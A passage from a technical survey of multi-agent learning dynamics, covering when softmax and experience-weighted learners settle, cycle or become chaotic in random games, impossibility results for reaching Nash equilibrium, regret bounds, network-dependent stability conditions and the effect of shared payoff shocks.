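|---|---|---|
| Clearly shared, $\Gamma > 0$ | One resting point | Many resting points |
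| Nearly unrelated, $\Gamma \approx 0$ | One resting point | Often cycles |
| Opposed, $\Gamma < 0$ | One resting point | Mostly chaos, with cycles near the boundary |

Agents that forget quickly never favour any action strongly, so they have little reason to react to each other. If they remember more and share interests, an action that suits one agent probably suits the other too, and they can settle on any of several combinations of actions. If their interests conflict instead, when one agent improves its payoff, the other has a reason to change its own action.

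Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because any forgetting makes play converge instead of circling endlessly, as it otherwise does in rock-paper-scissors. The unstable region widens as $\Gamma$ rises from −1 to 0. The motion is most complicated at $\Gamma \approx -0.6$ with long memories, and Galla and Farmer say they don't know why.

For unrelated payoffs, a short calculation locates the boundary. Let $q = N\sum_i x_i^2$ measure how concentrated a player's choices are, so that $q = 1$ if it uses all $N$ actions equally and $q = N$ if it always uses the same one. Against a concentrated opponent, fewer random payoffs average out, and the expected payoffs of a player's own actions differ more. In suitable units their variance is $q$. A softmax learner that faces these payoffs will itself have a concentration of $e^{q/\lambda^2}$. At a resting point the two players are equally concentrated,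 so

$$q = e^{q/\lambda^2}, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\ln q}{q} = \frac{1}{\lambda^2}.$$

The left-hand side of the second equation is at most $1/e$, so there is no solution when $\lambda$ is below $\sqrt{e} \approx 1.65$. Each player's concentration then increases the other's without limit.

This calculation expresses $\lambda$ in units of the typical difference between the expected payoffs of two actions when the opponent chooses all actions with equal probability. If individual payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 and there are 50 actions, this unit is about $1/\sqrt{50} = 0.14$, and the boundary is at 0.23 on the scale of the payoffs.

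Galla and Farmer report that pooled fits to human experiments give $\lambda \approx 0.03$, which would put people in or near the chaotic region unless the game is close to zero-sum. They warn that these experiments used games with few actions and that the estimates varied considerably between games. The comparison also depends on the units the experimenters used for payoffs.

Learning can be chaotic even in small games. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues examined every type of game with two players and two actions. When best replies cycle and the players adapt quickly, experience-weighted learning commonly produces either regular cycles or low-dimensional chaos. When the players have a strong incentive to coordinate, it converges to a pure equilibrium.

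### Predicting chaotic agents

Even when a chaotic process follows a completely deterministic rule, a tiny error in measuring today's strategies grows exponentially and eventually makes forecasts useless. How much an observer can learn from past data depends on the dimension of the motion, which is roughly the number of independent ways it varies.

One way to forecast is to find a past moment that resembles the present and see what happened next. If a useful match must agree to within a tenth of the range in every dimension, this method needs on the order of 100 records in two dimensions and around $10^{20}$ in 20 dimensions. Galla and Farmer therefore conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable, meaning that every learning algorithm would end in high-dimensional chaos. They simulated only experience-weighted learning, so their evidence for this is indirect.

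A low-dimensional cycle may persist even though a player who spots the pattern should be able to exploit it. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues doubt that such players will always prosper and make the cycle disappear, because forecasting takes resources and several players trying to outguess one another can create new, complicated dynamics.

Some statistical features of chaotic play are predictable. Galla and Farmer found that total payoffs change in bursts separated by calm periods, much like prices in financial markets. In their most complicated example, a move could have a probability as low as $10^{-72}$ for a long time and then suddenly become one of the most likely. Someone who tested such agents only during a calm period could wrongly conclude that they had settled. The opposite mistake is also possible, because in some simulations by Sanders and colleagues, play looked chaotic for a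 long time and then quickly settled, especially when $\lambda$ was small and payoffs were weakly positively correlated.

### More players

With $p$ players, Sanders and colleagues set the correlation between any two players' payoffs in the same outcome to $\Gamma/(p-1)$. The competition parameter $\Gamma$ then ranges from −1 for zero-sum games to $p-1$ for common-interest games.

The concentration argument extends to this case. A player's expected payoffs now depend on how concentrated all $p-1$ opponents are, so their variance is $q^{p-1}$ instead of $q$. At $\Gamma = 0$ the boundary becomes

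$$\lambda = \sqrt{(p-1)\,e},$$

which is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three, 5.2 for 11 and 16.5 for 101. For a large number of players, the boundary is almost the same for every $\Gamma$ between −1 and 0. Zero-sum games lose their special status, and with three or more players they are chaotic over a whole range of positive $\lambda$.

Sanders and colleagues infer that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players. For any fixed $\lambda$, learners stop converging to a unique resting point once there are enough of them. Beyond that number, learners with conflicting interests usually behave chaotically, while those with shared interests have many resting points.

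The simulations could test this only for small games, because a game with 10 players and 10 actions each has 100 billion payoffs. Sanders and colleagues simulated two to five players, with 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions per player respectively, and ran each setting from 500 starting points. The unstable region did grow with the number of players. With two players the predicted boundary matched the simulations well, but with five it lay at a higher $\lambda$ than the observed one, perhaps because four actions are far from the infinite number that the theory assumes. The calculation also fails for $\Gamma > 0$, so the evidence there comes only from simulations. In the maps of these results, any run that had neither come to rest nor repeated itself after 500,000 steps counted as chaotic.

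A further difficulty is that the unit of $\lambda$ changes with the number of players. In a game with $p$ players, if payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 and all of a player's opponents choose evenly among $N$ actions, the expected payoffs of the player's own actions differ by about $N^{-(p-1)/2}$. With 50 actions, this is 0.14 for two players, 0.02 for three and 0.003 for four. On the scale of individual payoffs, the boundary therefore falls from 0.23 to 0.047 to 0.008. If new players join but payoffs and forgetting stay the same, learners that start by choosing evenly are more likely to stay near that state. The prediction of widespread chaos therefore applies to agents that can detect, and respond strongly to, very small differences in average payoff.

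The model also assumes that every player affects every other and that payoffs in different outcomes are independent. *Relative population size, co-operation pressure and strategy correlation in two-population evolutionary dynamics* (2007), which studies a related model, calls full connectivity a crude approximation at best for real ecosystems. The two-service game has 1,000 players, yet gradual softmax learners settle in it at any $\lambda$ because payoffs depend only on how many agents use each service. Agents with only two actions don't fit the assumptions, and neither do agents that each interact with only a few others.

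Learners that settle usually don't reach a Nash equilibrium. Sanders and colleagues note that the resting points are equilibria only in the limit of no forgetting. Suppose an agent has two actions, and one always has a payoff 1 higher than the other. An agent with $\lambda = 1$ takes the better action 73% of the time, and one with $\lambda = 5$ only 55% of the time, although both would gain by always taking it. In large random games with many players, agents at the resting points choose all actions almost equally often. With 101 players at the boundary, $q$ is about 1.01, so the probability of a typical action is within about 10% of what it would be if all actions were equally likely. Fast forgetting produces stability partly by making agents insensitive to payoffs.

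### Can any rule always reach equilibrium?

Convergence can fail under many learning rules, not only under experience-weighted learning in random games, where it can give way to chaos. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. The replicator dynamics, best replies and softmax learning are all uncoupled.

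One of their proofs uses a game with three players and two actions. Suppose three agents each choose a morning or an evening slot. Agent 1 gets a payoff of 1 if its slot differs from agent 2's, agent 2 if its slot differs from agent 3's, and agent 3 if its slot differs from agent 1's. Otherwise, an agent gets 0. In the only equilibrium, each agent picks each slot with probability 1/2.

Now suppose success in the morning is worth 1.5 to agent 3. In equilibrium agent 3 must be indifferent between the slots, so agent 1 must choose the morning with probability 0.6. The other two still choose evenly. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must leave agent 1 at 0.6 in this game. But agent 1's own payoffs haven't changed, and it cannot take agent 3's payoffs into account, so it must also stay at 0.6 in the original game.

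The same reasoning applies to every probability near 1/2 and to all three agents. So in the original game, if one agent drifts away from 1/2 while the others stay there, the rule does not push it back. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the rule responds to small disturbances around the equilibrium. The diagonal entries of $J$ are all zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. The theorem requires every small disturbance to die out exponentially. This happens only if all eigenvalues have negative real parts, which is impossible when they sum to zero.

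In the original game, softmax learners with $\lambda > 0.25$ return to 1/2 after a small disturbance. But they don't reach the equilibrium of the modified game, because forgetting keeps agent 1 from staying at 0.6 while agent 2 chooses evenly.

The theorem does not rule out reaching equilibrium in every case. Uncoupled rules can reach it in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum and potential games, where a player's own payoffs reveal something about the others'. Agents that disclosed their payoffs to each other would no longer have to follow uncoupled rules. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* also shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can almost surely reach a pure equilibrium if one exists.

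In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) describe a game in which no rule leads players to equilibrium from every starting point, even if it can use everyone's payoffs. The result covers deterministic, continuous rules that depend only on the current strategies. The proof, set out in an earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a six-sided loop. Because the loop has a hole and the space of strategies doesn't, players starting from some points never reach the loop. For a similar reason, you can't move every point of a disc smoothly onto its rim, since points on opposite sides of the centre go opposite ways and some point between them never reaches the rim.

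This game is degenerate, meaning its equilibria depend on exact ties between payoffs that generic games lack. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the proof also uses a strict definition of convergence, which treats all equilibria on the loop alike. Under a weaker definition, a trivial rule converges in every game by choosing one equilibrium in advance and moving straight towards it.

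This rule requires computing the equilibrium first, and computer scientists believe no efficient method exists for large games. Biggar and colleagues describe a second, more complicated family of rules that work in all non-degenerate games, but these too are infeasible to compute. They conjecture that this is always so: if some rule reached equilibrium in every game and each step were feasible to compute, there would be an efficient way to compute equilibria. The conjecture is hard to prove because such a rule could take exponentially many steps, so its existence would not directly provide an efficient method.

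Aiming for approximate equilibria doesn't remove the obstacle entirely. Milionis and colleagues show that, in a set of games with positive volume, no rule converges, in their strict sense, to the set of states where no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. With payoffs between 0 and 1, their technique works for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09. Players in these games could still move straight to one chosen equilibrium if they were able to compute it.

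### What learners with little regret achieve

Learners can achieve a weaker goal without knowing one another's payoffs. An agent's regret is the amount by which the best single action, chosen with hindsight and used in every round, would have beaten what the agent actually earned. Averaged over $T$ rounds, it is

$$R_i(T) = \max_a \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_i\big(a, s_{-i}(t)\big) - u_i\big(s(t)\big)\Big],$$

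where $s(t)$ lists everyone's actions in round $t$ and $s_{-i}(t)$ lists those of the other agents. Regret vanishes if $R_i(T)$ falls to zero or below as $T$ grows.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over outcomes in which no agent would do better on average by committing in advance to a single action while the others behaved as before. If every agent's regret vanishes, the distribution of outcomes in past play approaches the set of these equilibria. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues call this theorem a folk result.

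Here, "correlated" refers to the agents' actions. Agents that react to each other's past choices can end up with correlated actions even if they have independent payoffs, run on different models and share no information.

Softmax learners can achieve vanishing regret if they never forget and become more cautious over time. With payoffs between 0 and 1, $N$ actions and $\alpha = 0$, their regret is at most

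$$\frac{\ln N}{\beta T} + \frac{\beta}{8}.$$

The first term falls as the agents play more rounds, but the second remains unless $\beta$ shrinks too. With 50 actions, 10,000 rounds and the best choice of $\beta$, the bound is 0.014 per round. Permanent forgetting can keep regret from vanishing. The agent that takes the better of two actions only 73% of the time, for example, loses 0.27 per round forever.

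The guarantee does exclude some bad outcomes. If all 1,000 agents in the two-service game switch together from A to B and back, they wait 6.5 seconds on average, while an agent that stayed on A would wait about 3.5 seconds. This switching has high regret, so learners whose regret vanishes cannot continue it indefinitely.

However, it allows the cycle in the three-server game, in which P and Q earn half of what they would at the equilibrium. They have no regret, because always using server 1 or always using server 2 would have earned them no more than the cycle does, and always using server 3 would have earned them less. Milionis and colleagues, in their survey of related work, cite cases where average play has strong guarantees while actual play cycles or is chaotic.

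A coarse correlated equilibrium can even consist entirely of actions that are always worse than another available action. Suppose two agents earn 1 each if they use the same message format and 0 otherwise, and each can add a useless checking step that lowers its own payoff by 0.3. They alternate between the two formats together and always add the check, so each earns 0.7 per round. Committing to one format without the check would have earned 0.5, because the other agent uses that format only half the time. Neither agent therefore has any regret, yet each would gain 0.3 in every round by dropping the check.

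A correlated equilibrium, without the "coarse", rules this out because it requires that no agent could gain by replacing one of its actions with another whenever it would have used the first. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can reach a correlated equilibrium, although they cannot guarantee a Nash equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium need not be efficient either, and the cycle between P and Q also meets this stricter condition.

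How much agents lose by failing to settle depends on the game and on the size of their steps. In two-player zero-sum games, the replicator dynamics may never settle, but each player still earns its equilibrium payoff on average. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* finds that agents with closely aligned interests can do worse if they learn with fixed step sizes. They can remain in chaos with high regret, and their average performance stays below the equilibrium level as they keep miscoordinating over shared resources. The two-service agents with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ cycle regularly, but they also do worse than in equilibrium, waiting 5.2 seconds on average instead of 4. Any one of them could have cut its average wait to 3.7 seconds by always using A.

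## Many agents with few choices, and the effect of who meets whom

The last section's evidence for widespread chaos came mostly from games in which each player has many actions. Large populations of agents with only two actions each can also fail to settle if each pair of agents has a different relationship.

### The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game

Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2023) introduced a game of this kind in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*. They named it after the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, a physics model in which every pair of tiny magnets interacts with a random strength. Chan and Galla build a more general version from ordinary payoff tables. In each round, $N$ agents choose between A and B. Each agent plays a separate game with every other agent but must use the same action in all of them, and its payoffs are added together.

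Suppose that agent $i$ gets these payoffs from its game with agent $j$:

| | $j$ uses A | $j$ uses B |
|---|---|---|
| $i$ uses A | 6 | 3 |
| $i$ uses B | 3 | 4 |

For agent $i$, A is better by 3 if $j$ uses A and worse by 1 if $j$ uses B. This advantage combines a built-in preference for A, equal to $(3-1)/2 = 1$ whatever $j$ does, with a gain from matching $j$, equal to $(3+1)/2 = 2$, which is added when $j$ uses A and subtracted when $j$ uses B. Learning depends only on payoff differences, so the table affects agent $i$'s behaviour only through these two numbers. The second number is the link $J_{ij}$. If it is negative, agent $i$ does better by choosing differently from $j$.

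Let $m_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ uses A minus the probability that it uses B, so that $m_i = 0$ means a fair coin toss. Let $h_i$ be the sum of agent $i$'s built-in preferences over all its games. For softmax learners, and in a suitable unit of time,

$$\dot{m}_i = (1-m_i^2)\Big[\sum_j J_{ij}m_j + h_i - \lambda \ln\frac{1+m_i}{1-m_i}\Big].$$

Chan and Galla draw the links once from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/(N-1)$. The competition parameter $\Gamma$ is now the correlation between $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$. At $\Gamma = 1$, the two agents in each pair either both want to match or both want to differ, so this is a potential game. At $\Gamma = -1$, one agent in each pair wants to match and the other wants to differ.

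Without built-in preferences, the agents are at rest if they all toss fair coins. To see whether this state is stable, suppose that each $m_i$ moves slightly away from zero. The logarithm is then close to $2m_i$, and the deviations $y$ follow

$$\dot{y} = (J - 2\lambda I)\,y.$$

This is May's equation for a disturbed ecosystem, with $2\lambda$ as the rate at which each agent returns to its old behaviour. In a large population, the links amplify the fastest-growing pattern of deviations at rate $(1+\Gamma)\sigma$. The coin-tossing state therefore becomes unstable when $\lambda$ falls below

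$$\lambda_{\text{crit}} = \frac{(1+\Gamma)\,\sigma}{2}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the threshold is 0.5 for unrelated links and 0.25 at $\Gamma = -0.5$. Chan and Galla simulated 100 agents at $\Gamma = -0.5$, keeping the payoffs the same and changing only $\lambda$. All the agents ended up choosing evenly between their actions at $\lambda = 0.3$, but their strategies kept changing irregularly at $\lambda = 0.1$. Further simulations, with 20 games per setting and 40 starting points per game, showed the same three regimes as two-player games with many actions.

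### Built-in preferences and the option to abstain

Built-in preferences make learning more stable. An agent that chooses evenly reacts much more strongly to a small change in payoffs than one that already uses A 95% of the time, because the factor $1-m_i^2$ in the equation is 1 for the first agent and 0.19 for the second. If many agents have strong preferences, a disturbance dies out because few of them pass it on.

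Chan and Galla draw the preferences $h_i$ at random, with standard deviation $\Delta$. In one simulation with $\Delta = 0.5$, the agents settled at $\lambda = 0.2$, which is below the threshold of 0.25 that applies without preferences, but they did not settle at $\lambda = 0.05$. Preferences also change the resting point, because each agent now uses one of its actions more often than the other. When preferences are very strong, nearly every agent sticks to its favourite action.

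In another version of the game, some agents can abstain. Chan and Galla call them speculators, a term from models of financial markets. Taking part has a cost, and a speculator learns how often to use its single action. The other agents, called producers, always take part. A speculator gets a steady payoff from its games with producers, which has the same effect as a built-in preference, so more producers usually make learning more stable. A higher cost does too, because speculators then take part less often and influence each other less.

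Agents don't always settle even when they can abstain, and all three regimes still occur. In simulations with $\Gamma = -0.5$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and a moderate cost, learning was stable with few speculators, unstable with more, and stable again when almost everyone was a speculator. Speculators also took part less often as their share grew. Chan and Galla suggest this may be because there were fewer producers to profit from.

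### Satisfactory rewards instead of the best

Agents that settle may still do worse than they could. Suppose three agents choose between two services. Agents 1 and 2 do better on the same service, as do agents 2 and 3, but agents 1 and 3 do better on different ones. No arrangement satisfies all three pairs. A population of hundreds of agents has many such conflicts, and improving one pair's situation often makes several others worse.

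Garnier-Brun and colleagues measured the reward lost this way when links are fully reciprocal ($\Gamma = 1$) and agents have no built-in preferences. In their units, an agent's reward would have a standard deviation of 1 if everyone chose at random. The best possible average reward in a large population is 1.53. Agents with long memories that always chose the action with the better score reached about 1.40, compared with about 1.01 at a typical resting point. Learning therefore brings agents to unusually good resting points, about 8% short of the optimum. A central planner who knew every link could in principle do better, but the known methods for finding the exact optimum take time that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

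The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of outcome "satisficing", a blend of "satisfying" and "sufficing". With fully reciprocal links, every agent has a positive reward at a resting point, but some of these rewards are close to zero. The agents' starting behaviour largely determines who does well. In a large population, an agent's reward from one starting point is almost unrelated to its reward from another. Garnier-Brun and colleagues conjecture that tiny changes to the links would change which agents do well just as much.

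In *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, Bouchaud compares this game to glass, which also has a great many competing stable states and gets trapped in one that depends on its history. He stresses that such models show what could happen in an economy and are not established explanations of what does happen, and the same caution applies to populations of AI agents.

### Is a long memory good or bad?

Garnier-Brun and colleagues conclude that a long memory helps agents learn, but Chan and Galla find that it makes learning unstable. These results seem to conflict mostly because the two learning rules scale payoffs differently.

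In Chan and Galla's rule, as in Galla and Farmer's, each score is a total of past payoffs in which older payoffs count for less. Agents with longer memories therefore have larger differences between their scores and favour the better action more strongly, which corresponds to a smaller $\lambda$.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues multiply each new payoff by $\alpha$:

$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \alpha R_i(t),$$

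where $R_i$ is the payoff from using A and $-R_i$ the payoff from using B. The score is now an average, and for an action that always pays 1 it approaches 1 for any $\alpha$. A longer memory makes the average smoother without making the agent more decisive. Chan and Galla show that $\alpha$ drops out of the equation for this rule when agents learn slowly. If we compare the two equations, $1/(2\beta)$ plays the part of $\lambda$.

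So the harmful "long memory" in one paper means strong decisiveness, while the harmful "short memory" in the other means overreaction to recent events. In one simulation with nearly reciprocal links, agents that remembered only the last round ended up in a two-round cycle, with about half of them switching each round. They overshot for the same reason as the 1,000 agents that all moved to the faster service at once.

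The main results of Garnier-Brun and colleagues are for fully decisive agents ($\lambda = 0$). This value is below Chan and Galla's threshold for every $\Gamma$ above $-1$, so the theory predicts no single stable resting point. The simulations match this prediction. Agents with long memories get stuck in one of many resting points if their links are reciprocal enough, and behave chaotically if the links are closer to unrelated.

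The papers also measure different things. Chan and Galla ask whether agents converge to a unique resting point. If agents have no built-in preferences, they choose between their two actions with equal probability at that point, and their average reward is zero. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither action is better against opponents who choose at random. But decisive agents with reciprocal links reach an average reward of 1.40 in the regime with many resting points.

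Agents can earn more by never settling. When links are mostly but not completely opposed, the only Nash equilibrium in the model of Garnier-Brun and colleagues is again coin-tossing. Their agents instead cycled and earned a positive average reward, although some were losing at any given moment.

A little randomness can also help. With reciprocal links, Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that average reward rose as they made agents slightly less decisive, then fell as they made them less decisive still. Occasional mistakes let a population leave a poor resting point and find a better one. With this randomness, the population never settles completely. It stays near one arrangement for a long time, then drifts to another, and the stays get longer as the game goes on.

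### Connections matter more than the number of agents

Sanders and colleagues found that learners become less likely to settle as the number of players grows. Chan and Galla's threshold, however, doesn't contain the number of agents, $N$, because they weaken each link as they add agents, so that an agent's total incentive stays about the same size. With $\sigma = 1$ and 100 agents, a typical link has a strength of 0.1.

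Suppose instead that links keep a typical strength $s$ and that each agent interacts with $k$ others. Random pushes partly cancel, so $\sigma = s\sqrt{k}$, and for large $k$ the threshold becomes roughly

$$\lambda_{\text{crit}} = \frac{(1+\Gamma)\,s\sqrt{k}}{2}.$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $\Gamma = -0.5$, it is 0.25 for 101 agents that all interact with each other and 0.5 for 401 such agents. If each of the 401 agents interacts with only 100 others, it is still 0.25.

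Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, reached the same conclusion for agents with many actions. They studied random payoffs, with $\Gamma$ between $-1$ and 0, in networks where every agent interacts directly with the same number of neighbours, $k$. Their stability condition depends on $k$ but not on the total number of agents.

For $\Gamma = 0$, we can find the boundary with the concentration argument from the last section. Each neighbour adds its own random variation to an agent's expected payoffs, so the variance is $kq$ instead of $q$, and the boundary is

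$$\lambda = \sqrt{k\,e}.$$

In a ring, each agent has two neighbours and the boundary is 2.3, however long the ring is. When 50 agents all interact with each other, the boundary is 11.5. Both values are in units of the typical difference between two actions' expected payoffs against one neighbour that chooses each action with equal probability.

Hussain and Belardinelli tested the prediction on randomly drawn games with 50 actions per agent. In rings, adding agents did not change how much forgetting they needed, but when every agent interacted with every other, larger populations needed more. The measured boundaries were somewhat higher than the theoretical ones, partly because some slow learners had not yet settled after 75,000 steps.

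### How much exploration guarantees convergence?

These results describe typical random games. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* that, under certain conditions, softmax learners always converge to a unique resting point. They call $\lambda$ the exploration rate because agents with a higher $\lambda$ try inferior actions more often.

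Any one of three conditions is enough:

- Each agent's $\lambda$ exceeds its number of neighbours times the largest change in the payoff of any of its actions that one neighbour can cause by switching. Agents with few neighbours can therefore explore less than agents with many.
- Every agent's $\lambda$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,k_{\max}$, where $k_{\max}$ is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. To find $c$, add the two agents' payoffs in each outcome of the game on a link, and take the norm of the resulting table, which measures its size. The largest such norm over all links is $c$.
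- If every link carries the same game, $\tfrac{1}{2}c\rho$ is enough. Here $\rho$ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly disturbances can spread through it. It never exceeds $k_{\max}$.

For example, suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors pays $+1$ and a loss pays $-1$, but a tie pays one agent 0.5 and the other $-0.3$. The payoffs then sum to 0.2 in a tie and to zero otherwise, so $c = 0.2$. The second condition requires $\lambda > 0.2$ in a ring of any size, but $\lambda > 4.9$ for 50 agents that all interact. If the two payoffs on every link always sum to zero, then $c = 0$ and any positive $\lambda$ is enough.

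The third condition helps when a few agents have most of the connections. In a star, where one central agent interacts with 100 others that don't interact with each other, $k_{\max}$ is 100 but $\rho$ is only 10.

High exploration has a cost, because agents often choose worse actions. If an agent at a resting point uses action $i$ with probability $x_i$, it could gain

$$\lambda\Big(\ln x_{\max} - \sum_i x_i\ln x_i\Big)$$

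by always using its best action, where $x_{\max}$ is its highest probability. A network that allows lower exploration can therefore bring agents closer to a Nash equilibrium.

Agents may also settle when none of the conditions holds. For the two-service game, the second condition requires a $\lambda$ of roughly 5, but gradual learners settle in this game at any $\lambda$. So a large number of connections is not enough to predict instability either.

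The conditions do capture how the required exploration changes with the network. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of this work, reports simulations of two three-action games, with the same game on every link. The lowest $\lambda$ at which all runs settled stayed the same as the ring grew longer. It rose in proportion to the number of agents in fully connected populations, and more slowly in stars.

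### Random networks

Real networks are rarely perfect rings or stars. In *Convergence and Connectivity*, Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) connect each pair of agents independently with probability $p$. They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the spectral radius is at most

$$(N-1)p + \sqrt{2(N-1)p(1-p)\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}} + \frac{2}{3}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

The first term is the average number of neighbours. If it stays fixed, the other terms grow only slowly with $N$. With 10 neighbours on average and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 29 for 200 agents and 36 for 20,000. If every agent interacted with every other, the spectral radius would rise from 199 to 19,999.

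To guarantee convergence, $\lambda$ must exceed this bound multiplied by the strength of the payoffs. The theorem as printed omits the payoff factor, but the lemma it relies on includes that factor. The theorem also assumes that agents play the same game on every link.

Leonte and colleagues simulated up to 200 agents for 4,000 rounds, with 50 runs per setting in their main comparison. In the rock-paper-scissors game with payoffs of 0.5 and $-0.3$ for ties, agents with $p = 0.05$ could settle with $\lambda$ below 2 even in populations of more than 150. With $p = 0.75$, learning could fail with as few as 25 agents. Each agent had only about 7 neighbours in the larger population, compared with 18 in the smaller one. Density had the same effect in a game with different payoffs on each link, which suggests the pattern doesn't depend on repeating one game throughout the network.

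They also divided 200 agents into five communities. Pairs from different communities interacted with probability 0.1, and the probability within a community varied by community. Over 1,024 runs, agents in sparser communities tended to change their strategies less at the end of learning. This suggests that one part of a network can be nearly settled while a denser part still fluctuates, so an observer who monitors only some of the agents could reach the wrong conclusion about the others.

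Designers can sometimes control these connections. Leonte and colleagues give the examples of the communication range of robots in a swarm and the density of sensors in a network. It would be harder to limit connections among AI agents that trade in an open market, where any agent's order can change the price for everyone.

### When agents have the same payoffs

Chan and Galla draw the links of different pairs independently, which may be a poor assumption for AI agents. Two agents with the same model, tools and instructions may gain and lose from the same things and affect others in the same way. If so, their rows in the table of links would be nearly identical, and so would their columns.

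Garnier-Brun and colleagues briefly consider an extreme case in which every agent's payoff depends in the same way on the population's average choice. If this is the only interaction, the agents all come to favour the same action when they gain from agreeing with the majority and are decisive enough. Otherwise they all choose at random.

The theorems of Leonte and colleagues also involve repeated payoffs, since agents play the same game on every link. Their networks with communities have groups that differ in who meets whom but have the same payoffs. Neither set-up has several groups with different payoffs.

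We can extend Chan and Galla's equation to this case. Suppose 100 agents form 10 groups of 10 identical copies. The copies in a group have practically the same incentives, so differences between their strategies usually fade and the group behaves like a single player. But if copies do better by choosing different actions and $\lambda$ is very small, they may split between the two actions.

The population then has only 10 distinct players, but the links between them are stronger. Ten independent random pushes partly cancel and typically add up to about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times one push, whereas ten identical pushes add up to 10 times one push. The threshold therefore rises by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. At $\Gamma = -0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, it rises from 0.25 to about 0.79, so agents that would have settled at $\lambda = 0.3$ no longer do. For groups of $n$ copies, the factor is $\sqrt{n}$.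 The formula is accurate only when there are many groups. With only 10, the threshold would vary considerably from game to game.

The threshold can rise even if the agents in a group aren't exact copies. If a fraction $v$ of the variance of the links is common to all copies in a group, the threshold rises by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{vn}$, as long as this factor is well above 1. With groups of 50, the threshold would more than double even if only 10% of the variance were common.

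The effect depends on whether the copies influence others in the same way. If they have identical incentives but unrelated effects on other agents, only the rows repeat. Those effects then partly cancel as before, and for unrelated links ($\Gamma = 0$) the threshold doesn't change. An analyst would therefore need to measure how agents affect each other's payoffs as well as how similarly they respond.

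The simulations with the same game on every link fit this reasoning. In fully connected populations, the exploration agents needed grew in proportion to the number of agents, rather than to the square root of that number, as one would expect if the links were independent and random.

Repeated payoffs can also stabilise a population. In the two-service game, all 1,000 agents have the same payoffs, and each agent that joins a service makes it less attractive to the others. These effects also add up, but they push gradual learners back towards the equilibrium.

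## Payoff shocks that hit many agents at once

So far the payoffs have stayed fixed while the agents learned. In practice, outages, price swings and faulty updates make them fluctuate. In a large population, fluctuations that hit each agent separately average out, but a shared shock, which hits every user of a strategy at once, does not.

### Why shared shocks don't average out

Suppose each of $n$ agents gets a payoff with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two payoffs have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average payoff is then

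$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1-\rho}{n} + \rho\right].$$

The first term shrinks as the population grows, but the second doesn't. With 10,000 agents and $\rho = 0$, the variance is $0.0001\,\sigma^2$, so the average payoff typically deviates from its mean by 1% as much as a single agent's payoff does. With $\rho = 0.3$, the variance is $0.30007\,\sigma^2$ and the typical deviation is 55% as large as a single agent's, and adding another million agents would barely reduce either.

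We can also express this as an effective number of agents, the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much. For 10,000 agents, it is 3.3 at $\rho = 0.3$ and only about 900 even at $\rho = 0.001$.

The smooth equations of the earlier sections rely on averaging, so they fail when shocks are shared. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014), in *Imitation dynamics with payoff shocks*, give the example of squirrels, which can store many nuts or few. Storing many helps in a long winter but exposes the squirrel to predators, and the winter is equally long for every squirrel. Traffic likewise delays everyone who chose the same road.

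### A strategy that wins on average and dies out

Suppose agents spend what they earn on running copies of themselves. Strategies A and B start with the same large number of users. In each round, strategy A multiplies its number of users by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance, while strategy B keeps its number constant.

If every user of A has its own draw, about half of them do well in each round and the group grows by a factor of

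$$\frac{1.5 + 0.6}{2} = 1.05.$$

After 50 rounds A has about 92% of the population.

If all users of A share one draw, the whole group grows by half or shrinks by 40%. A good round and a bad round together multiply its size by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so the typical factor per round is the geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$. After 25 good and 25 bad rounds, A has 7% of the population, and in the long run it dies out.

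The expected number of A's users still grows by 5% per round, because a few very lucky runs produce enormous groups. But the probability that A has more users than it started with falls from 14% after 100 rounds to about 0.014% after 1,000.

A can still spread when agents' draws are partially correlated. Suppose each agent sometimes follows the common draw and otherwise makes its own. In a large population, the group grows by a factor of $1.05 + 0.45\sqrt{\rho}$ or $1.05 - 0.45\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two agents' draws. The product of these factors falls below 1 only when $\rho$ exceeds 0.51. At $\rho = 0.3$, A still spreads by about 2% per round.

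An operator could also limit the damage by diversifying. If it puts a quarter of its budget into A and the rest into B, and restores this split after every round, each round multiplies the budget by 1.125 or 0.9. The geometric mean is 1.006, which is higher than for either strategy alone.

### The stochastic replicator equation

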